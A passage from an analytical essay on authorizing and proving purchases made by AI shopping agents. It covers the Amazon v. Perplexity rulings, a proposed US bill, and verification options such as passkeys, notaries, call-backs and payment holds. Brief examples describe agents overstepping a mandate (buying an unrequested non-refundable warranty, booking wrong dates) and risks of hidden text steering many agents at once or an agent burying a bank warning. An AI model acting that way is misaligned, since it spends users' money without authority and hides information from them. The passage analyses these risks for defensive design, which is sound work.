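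The rule fits the better mandate designs, in which the agent has its own key. Ana could sign an open mandate with a qualified signature, but the final order, signed with the agent's key, would not have the same legal status.

### Does the platform have to agree?

An agent may have its user's permission to shop on a website whose owner has forbidden agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over this conflict. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and objected that Comet did not identify the agent. Identifying it would have allowed Amazon to block it.

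Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer without permission. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had obtained there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that held a company liable for continuing to have messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed. According to JOLT Digest, this approach sharply distinguishes the user's consent from the platform's authorization.

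The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the result on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and the Assistant is a tool, so the customer accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

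The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal, because it found that Amazon had sued the wrong party over the access. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, so a customer who uses one may be breaking a contract. The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort.

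OpenAI's Dots work on their own computers, so a shop might receive requests directly from a machine OpenAI controls. A court could then find that OpenAI, rather than the customer, accessed the shop.

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

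The dealer will use this reasoning to argue that if the agent's visit to a website counts as Ana's, so does its purchase. The argument is not decisive, because Smith limited the ruling to computer access and said the court was not creating a general law of AI agents. But treating an agent as a tool can protect a user's freedom to use it while making it harder for the user to disown what it does.

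### What the AI AGENT Act would change

Congress is considering a bill that would give users a right to send agents to large platforms. Senator Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it.

The U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 2026 would let users appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and manage settings for them. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to provide an interface for such agents on fair terms, but could set reasonable security conditions. An ordinary van dealer would not be covered. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees independent agents as a potential counterweight to the platforms, since they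 could help people avoid manipulative designs and find better deals.

In return for access, agents would have duties that users could not waive. They would have to follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care, protect the user's data, avoid serving themselves at the user's expense, and record their actions in real time. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them for violations. The draft also prohibited an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission. This resembles the rule for powers of attorney, where a human agent needs an express grant to delegate.

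The standards NIST identifies or develops would have to make delegation verifiable, limited in scope and revocable, and cover checks on an agent's identity and registration. The June draft gave NIST 180 days, which looks short given how unfinished the existing protocols are.

The bill would help Ana argue that buying a non-refundable warranty went against her reasonable expectations, and would require the agent to keep records she could use. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not determine when an agent legally binds its user or who bears the loss from an unauthorized act. It also assumes that agents use a separate interface, so it does not address an agent that operates the user's own browser, as Comet's does.

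### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". In Wagman's example, a user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family vacation. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget and every seller delivers what the agent ordered, but the family does not get the trip they asked for. Wagman thinks payment systems can verify permission to spend but not whether the agent used its judgment as the user intended.

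An obvious reply from agency law is that people have delegated judgment for centuries. An owner who sends a buyer to a horse auction expects the buyer to decide which horse is sound. If the buyer chooses badly but stays within the authority given, the owner still has to pay the seller, who had no way to know what the owner privately wanted. A general power of attorney also lets the human agent choose the terms. On this view, "a used van for at most $18,000" gave Ana's agent permission to judge as well as to spend, because no one can choose a used van without judgment.

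If the argument is that nobody can authorize an agent to use judgment, this reply defeats it. However, while the choice of hotel may be a matter of judgment, booking the wrong weekend is not if the user specified the dates. The agent's judgment also has to stay within the task. Ana's instruction plainly covers choosing between two vans, but whether it covers buying a separate product with the van is much more doubtful. Wagman suggests that a mandate include rules such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me," which would mark that boundary in advance.

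When an agent stays within its budget but does something the user didn't want, existing contract and payment rules usually leave the loss with the user first, as long as the seller acts honestly and has no reason to suspect a problem. Wagman's claim that no rule decides who bears this loss is therefore slightly too strong. But the rules are much less clear about whether the user can recover the loss from anyone else. Ashurst also finds it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions.

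The comparison with human agents is weakest here. The law binds owners to their buyers' bad decisions partly because a buyer owes the owner loyalty and care and can be sued for failing in either. An AI agent has no such duties and no assets to pay damages. Wagman proposes an enforceable duty of loyalty and a rule that puts losses on whoever could have prevented them most cheaply, much as card networks moved some counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip cards. If an agent misreads a clear instruction, that would often be the company that built it. If the instruction never mentioned warranties, it might be Ana, who could have added two words, or the company, which could have designed the agent to check with her. Until a legislature or court adopts a rule, her claim against the company depends largely on general consumer law and the company's terms of service.

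## Choosing how much proof to require

While the law is unsettled, banks and merchants have to decide for themselves how much proof of authorization to require before they let an agent's act go through. Requiring a notary for every grocery order would be excessive, but a log entry alone shouldn't be enough to transfer someone's house.

The table shows which of the opening section's claims each of the eight options supports. It assumes each option is done well, so the passkey signs itemized terms on a trusted surface and the notary follows the rules. The grades and most of the last column are judgments, because there is little data on how often these checks fail.

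| Option | Strong support | Weak support | Who must be trusted | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own log of a click | None | She took part herself; she saw the terms | The agent company | The agent clicked, or the log omits what the screen showed |
| Standing access token | None | It was Ana; approval still in force | The company that issued the token, such as her bank | The permission is too broad to settle the dispute |
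| Passkey approval of each act | She took part herself; act within approval; approval still in force; record unaltered | It was Ana; she saw the terms | Whoever runs the approval screen | She taps without reading |
| Signed mandate with limits | Act within approval, for limits that software can check; record unaltered | It was Ana; she took part herself; she saw the terms; approval still in force | Whoever runs the approval screen, and whoever checks the limits | Nobody wrote down the limit that mattered |
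| Confirmation through a second channel | Approval still in force | It was Ana; she took part herself; she saw the terms; act within approval | Whoever keeps her contact details | A scammer has coached her to say yes |
| Approval by two people | None | She saw the terms; she understood them; nobody coerced her | Both approvers, and whoever runs their screens | The second person relies on the first |
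| Live witness, such as a remote notary | Record unaltered | It was Ana; she took part herself; she saw the terms; she understood them; nobody coerced her | The notary and the video platform | Someone uses fake or borrowed notary credentials |
| Delay with notice and a right to cancel | None | Nobody coerced her; act within approval; approval still in force | Whoever holds the money and sends the notice | She never sees the notice |

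None of the eight methods gives strong evidence that Ana understood the terms or that nobody coerced her. The mandate is weak evidence that she took part in the purchase, because she approved only limits beforehand and was asleep when it happened. A delay proves very little, but it can prevent the loss, which may matter more to her than winning a dispute later.

### Asking again, or asking someone else

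Second-channel confirmation means contacting the principal by a route the request did not use. For example, the bank might call Ana at a number it had on file before the order arrived. An attacker who controls her agent or email would then have to control her phone too.

Companies need the same precaution when a supplier emails new bank details, because the email may come from a criminal. In Singapore, losses to this kind of fraud nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, an average of about S$219,000 across 262 cases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The police advise businesses to always verify such instructions, but their figures do not show how many victims did not call to check.

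American figures also don't show how often a call-back or a second signature stopped a theft. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 76 percent of organizations faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, which measures only exposure. OrboGraph, which sells fraud detection for checks, warns that criminals manipulate approval chains and that fake voices and video make call-backs less reliable. The case for calling back therefore rests mainly on its logic and on individual frauds that a phone call exposed, such as the false deeds described earlier.

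Approval by two people protects a company against one careless or dishonest employee. It helps much less if both people read the same screen, as the Bybit signers did, or if the second assumes the first has checked. A better arrangement would show the second approver the terms in separate software and ask for a decision before revealing the first approver's answer.

A consumer could also have a second approver. In April 2026 India's central bank proposed that payments above ₹50,000 (about $540) by people who are 70 or older or have disabilities might need approval from a "trusted person" they had nominated. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) notes that customers could opt out. A relative who could only veto payments could not spend Ana's money, but a relative who was pressuring her could block her payment to a lawyer or her deposit on a new apartment.

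### Making the payment wait

Since October 15, 2025, Singapore's major banks have held digital transfers for 24 hours once more than half of an account's balance leaves within a day. The rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000. It is the closest thing to a real-world test of a waiting period, but it began alongside many other measures, so its effect is hard to isolate.

Scam losses in Singapore fell 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, after falling 4.3 percent the year before. Cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell 24.5 percent, while all cases fell 14.4 percent. A hold on large outflows should produce this pattern. But over the same period the government issued anti-scam directives to Apple, Google and Meta and introduced caning for scam offenses, and the police do not separate the effects of these measures. And the average loss per elderly victim rose from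 S$35,374 to S$42,347.

The evidence for intervening before money is sent is more direct. The Singapore Police Force estimates that its Anti-Scam Centre and partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in those six months by contacting people at various stages of a scam. That figure depends on a guess about what the victims would otherwise have paid, but it is large compared with the S$410.6 million that victims did lose. In 80.8 percent of reported scams, the victims made the transfers themselves, so a better identity check would have correctly identified them without stopping the payment.

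The Singapore hold also delays honest customers' transfers. Fintech News Singapore describes letters to a newspaper from people affected, including one who was moving money to another account in the same name. The banks replied that they cannot confirm who owns an account at another bank, and that scammers have moved money through victims' own accounts. The banks have exempted some routine payments, such as recurring bills.

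India's central bank has proposed a shorter delay, of up to one hour, for transfers above ₹10,000 to a new recipient, during which the payer could cancel. NewKerala's *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay on Large Digital Payments to Combat Fraud* quotes the bank as saying that a lag "breaks the fraudster's psychological control." That is plausible for a scam that depends on panic, but a patient scammer can stay on the phone for an hour. Electronic Payments International reports that the delay would not apply to payments to merchants, so it would not have slowed Ana's payment to the dealer.

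A delay works best if the money has not yet been sent and the notice reaches the principal without passing through the agent. For example, an agent that manages Ana's inbox could file the warning under "promotions", where she might not see it.

### What a check costs

A remote notarization costs more than the few dollars that most states allow for one in person. The Florida Senate's *Fees for online notarization* (2025) caps the fee for the notarial act at $25 and treats the platform's services separately. Docusign, which sells electronic signing, says that remote notarization commonly costs about $25 and that a notary who travels to the signer costs $25 to more than $75. Published session times are harder to find than prices, so any estimate of the signer's time is a guess.

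Remote notarization can save money when it replaces an appointment that would have happened anyway. NotaryLive, another seller, cites an estimate that lenders save up to $444 per mortgage. Nobody would otherwise have taken Ana's warranty to a notary, so for her the whole fee would be an extra cost.

For ordinary online payments, the main drawback of requiring more proof may be that customers give up. Forter's *Free Payment Friction Audit* reports that one in four customers fail to complete an authentication request, but Forter sells a remedy for that problem. Microsoft ran a better test, sending a small random sample of payments for authentication starting in September 2019. According to Pinsent Masons' *E-commerce transactions stall when customers asked to authenticate*, many customers abandoned the checkout, but the article gives no rate, and many card issuers were not yet ready for the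 new European rules.

More recent data look better. *The conversion paradox*, by Batra and Blujdea of Stripe, covers payments Stripe handled after Japan made authentication compulsory in April 2025. Businesses there completed an average of 93 percent of sales, and disputes were more than 30 percent lower than a year earlier. But 60 percent of the payments passed without any action by the customer. If both figures cover the same payments and the other 40 percent all faced a challenge, up to 17.5 percent of those challenged did not finish. That is below Forter's figure but still a lot of lost sales. Stripe also sells authentication tools, and before the European rules took effect it publicized a forecast that they would cost Europe €57 billion (*SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe*).

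Authentication seems to reduce card fraud. The ECB (2025), announcing a joint report with the European Banking Authority, gives a card fraud rate 17 times higher when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), where the law does not require strong authentication. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of sellers involved. The benefit was less clear for bank transfers. Payment Expert (2025) notes that authenticated transfers can have higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, which the regulators think is probably because banks tend to apply the check to riskier transfers.

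Most people may welcome the interruption of an approval screen before a large payment. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Australian online shoppers in which 63 percent were interested in trying a shopping agent but only 4 percent wanted AI help at the point of payment. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes another survey, in which one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without approval.

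### A rule for deciding

A stronger check is worth its price if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

where *p*₀ is the probability of an unauthorized act without the check, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a remote notary would reduce the probability from 0.2 percent to 0.05 percent. These figures are illustrative. On an $18,000 purchase the check saves

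0.0015 × $18,000 = $27

on average, just above a $25 fee. On a $400 purchase it saves 60 cents. If the fee is the only cost, the notary starts to pay at about $16,700.

A small change in the costs reverses the answer for the van. If the session takes 15 minutes and Ana values her time at $20 an hour, the check costs $30. If the check also made 2 percent of genuine buyers give up, and each sale earned the dealer $1,500, the dealer would lose an average of another $30 in profit per buyer.

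Cheaper checks are worth using for much smaller amounts. A passkey approval that takes 20 seconds costs about 11 cents of Ana's time at the same rate. If it reduced the risk by as much as the notary did, it would be worth using on anything above about $74, including the $400 purchase. The loss should include only what she could not get back, so buying a $400 chair with free returns might risk only a few dollars.

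The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Payment fraud in the EEA was around 0.002 percent of the value of all transactions in 2024. At that rate, the expected loss on an $18,000 payment is 36 cents, so even a perfect check would not be worth $25. The 0.2 percent in the example is a hundred times higher, which might be reasonable for a large first payment to an unfamiliar dealer. This is a reason to choose checks by the risk of each payment, not just its size.

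It might also be reasonable for agents. Fraud statistics are a poor guide to disputes like Ana's, where an agent makes a genuine payment to an honest seller for something its user didn't want. Agent companies could estimate how often this happens from refunds and complaints, and a bank deciding how much proof to require should ask them for the figures.

### Where the rule misleads

Setting the level of proof by expected cost works much better for a bank that handles millions of payments than for a family with one house. A 0.1 percent chance of losing a $300,000 home has an expected cost of $300, but a family would rather pay a $300 bill than take that risk. Some harms, such as an operation the patient did not want, have no sensible price, so it is better to require a fixed minimum of proof for them than to calculate one.

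The rule also treats each purchase separately. Suppose 10,000 people each use an agent for an $18,000 purchase, with a 0.2 percent risk of losing the money. If the failures are independent, about 20 people lose a total of $360,000. But many agents run on the same few models, so hidden text that works on one agent may work on all of them. A 0.2 percent chance that all 10,000 people lose their money together has the same average loss, $360,000, but a worst case of $180 million. A bank that could absorb 20 refunds might not survive 10,000 at once. Checks on individual purchases don't cap the total loss, so the bank should also limit how much money agents of one type can move in an hour.

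Attackers respond to checks. If banks call customers about payments above $10,000, criminals will ask for $9,900. The fall in fraud among the checked payments then overstates the benefit of the calls, because some of the fraud has moved to smaller payments.

The party who chooses the check may not bear the loss. According to the ECB, customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the EEA in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying. A bank that bears the other 15 percent would save only about $4 of the $27, so it would decline to spend $25 on the check, even though the check saves more than it costs overall. Card payments can create the opposite incentive. Forter (2026) explains that when a payment completes the card networks' authentication procedure, liability for fraud moves from the merchant to the card issuer. A merchant might therefore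 want the check even if it doesn't reduce fraud.

### Three tiers of proof

The arrangement below is a proposal based on these drawbacks and failures, not an existing standard. It sorts actions by how much the principal could permanently lose. Software outside the agent should do the sorting.

For small, reversible acts, such as buying groceries or booking a hotel with free cancellation, a signed mandate and a prompt notice are enough. British contactless cards are a precedent. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), long let people pay up to £100 without a PIN, but banks had to ask for one after £300 in total or five payments in a row (FCA, *Contactless Payment Limits*, 2025). An agent's mandate needs a similar cap on total spending.

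Requiring a PIN for every contactless payment would be wasteful. The average payment is just under £18, according to UK Finance, and the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) gives a fraud rate of about 1.3p per £100, so the expected fraud on one payment is less than a quarter of a penny. If entering a PIN takes five seconds, it uses time worth about 1.4p at £10 an hour. The limits on contactless payments may be part of the reason fraud is so low, so this is only an argument against asking for a PIN every time. Since March 2026 the FCA has let payment companies set limits according to risk, and Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that these companies should consider letting customers choose their own.

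The evidence file for this tier would hold:

- the account the agent acted for, the agent's key and the company that runs it
- the signed mandate, with its limits and expiry time
- the order, price, payee and time
- the running total under the mandate
- the notice to the principal, with any cancellation or refund

**Large purchases**, and anything else expensive or hard to undo, need the principal's own approval of the itemized terms, given on a trusted surface with a passkey. For Ana's van, the bank would ask her one question about the most expensive term she could not reverse, and would call her only if something was unusual, such as a new payee or a recently replaced key.

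A delay is more useful before a purchase than during it. In March 2026 the Singapore bank DBS began imposing a 12-hour wait when a customer adds a payee, raises a transfer limit or changes contact details, according to Fintech News Singapore. A bank could require a similar wait when someone raises an agent's limits. Ana could then still buy a van on the day she found it, but an intruder could not raise her limit to $50,000 and spend the money within the hour.

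The file would hold everything in the first tier, and also:

- the identity check behind the account, including the documents and route used
- when the key was registered, whether copies of it exist and any recent account recovery
- the exact text on the approval screen and the signature that covers it
- the merchant's signed list of items, prices and refund terms
- the question about the terms and every answer she gave, including wrong ones
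- any fraud warning she saw
- proof that the bank checked for a cancellation just before paying
- a timestamp or log proof from an outside party
- the agent's steps and the pages it read, which the agent company would keep sealed unless there was a dispute

For deeds, medical decisions and similar acts, the agent may prepare the papers but not give the consent. Someone with no stake in the result should speak to the principal in private and ask them to explain the act in their own words. For a deed, the title company could choose a notary to do this. The company would also contact the owner at an address it found independently, then wait a few days before releasing the money.

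For an operation, the witness should normally be a clinician who can explain the risks and alternatives, because a notary could confirm the patient's name but not answer a question about the anesthetic. A second clinician could help when the patient's capacity is in doubt. In an emergency, a waiting period or the delay in getting a second signature could do more harm than the error these steps are meant to prevent, so the clinician should be able to skip them and record why.

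The file would hold everything in the second tier that applies, and also:

- the witness's name, qualification and employer, and any interest in the result
- each check the witness made, with its time and result
- who else was present, and whether the witness spoke to the principal alone
- the principal's explanation of the act, as a recording or in writing
- the contact details used for the second channel, and where they came from
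- the second approver's identity and separate decision, if there was one
- the start and end of the waiting period, when the notice arrived and any reply
- for treatment, the options discussed and any assessment of capacity
- if someone signed for the principal, proof of their authority
- the date for deleting recordings and other sensitive material

No single company should hold the whole file. The bank could keep an index with a hash of each part, so that an investigator knows what exists and whom to ask.

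### Who pays for stronger proof

Some people cannot pass a strong identity check. A refugee may have no passport, and someone who has just fled an abusive home may have left all their documents behind. If banks required a passport and a new phone for every purchase an agent makes, these people would lose a service that might help them more than it helps most people.

The tiers partly address this objection, because a small purchase needs a key and a limit but no fresh identity check. Where a check is needed, a relying party can accept other evidence, such as a visit to a branch or the oath of a witness who knows the person, which American notary law already allows. These alternatives are slower, and the witness option doesn't help someone who knows nobody with acceptable identification. A bank that requires strong proof should therefore publish how many applicants it turns away and why.

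Removing checks can also harm vulnerable people. Consumer Scotland, a statutory consumer body, argues that limits on contactless payments are a "beneficial friction point" for some customers, including people with visual impairments or poor mental health. It reports that 78 percent of the consumers who responded to the regulator's consultation wanted to keep the £100 limit. People who answer consultations are not typical, but the result suggests that not everyone wants fewer interruptions.

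A second objection is that people could lose their anonymity. Once agents can present a verified identity in a fraction of a second, a website loses little by asking for one, and people could have to give their legal name to read a newspaper or buy a book. Pseudonymous credentials and selective disclosure let merchants avoid this but give them no reason to. Merchants should therefore also have to show that an act belongs in a higher tier before they may demand a name. Even under that rule, the evidence file for a $17,400 van will identify its buyer, but most people already accept being identified when they register a vehicle.

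The most serious objection is that better proof will make it easier to blame the user. Ana reads the terms, answers the question and signs, and the bank treats the file as a complete defense, even if a scammer was on the phone throughout. Existing systems show signs of this. In Singapore, victims of certain scams bear the full loss if their bank and phone company carried out their legal duties, according to IRB Law. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that customers in several European countries bore more than half of the losses from card fraud.

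One reply is that weak evidence does not protect users either. If the only evidence is a log entry, Ana cannot show that the screen never mentioned a warranty, and the company that wrote the log has the advantage. A complete file can help both her and the bank, provided she gets a copy when the bank does.

That reply is sound but incomplete, because the person who approved a payment need not bear the loss. British rules have required banks to reimburse most victims of payment scams since October 2024, even though the victims approved the transfers. Similarly, when someone makes a contactless payment with a stolen card, the bank that let it through without a PIN generally has to refund it. If the same principle applied to agents, a company that chose a lighter check than the tier called for could not use the missing evidence against the customer. If the dealer's bank had accepted a $17,400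 payment on a standing token alone, the absence of Ana's signature would count against the bank.
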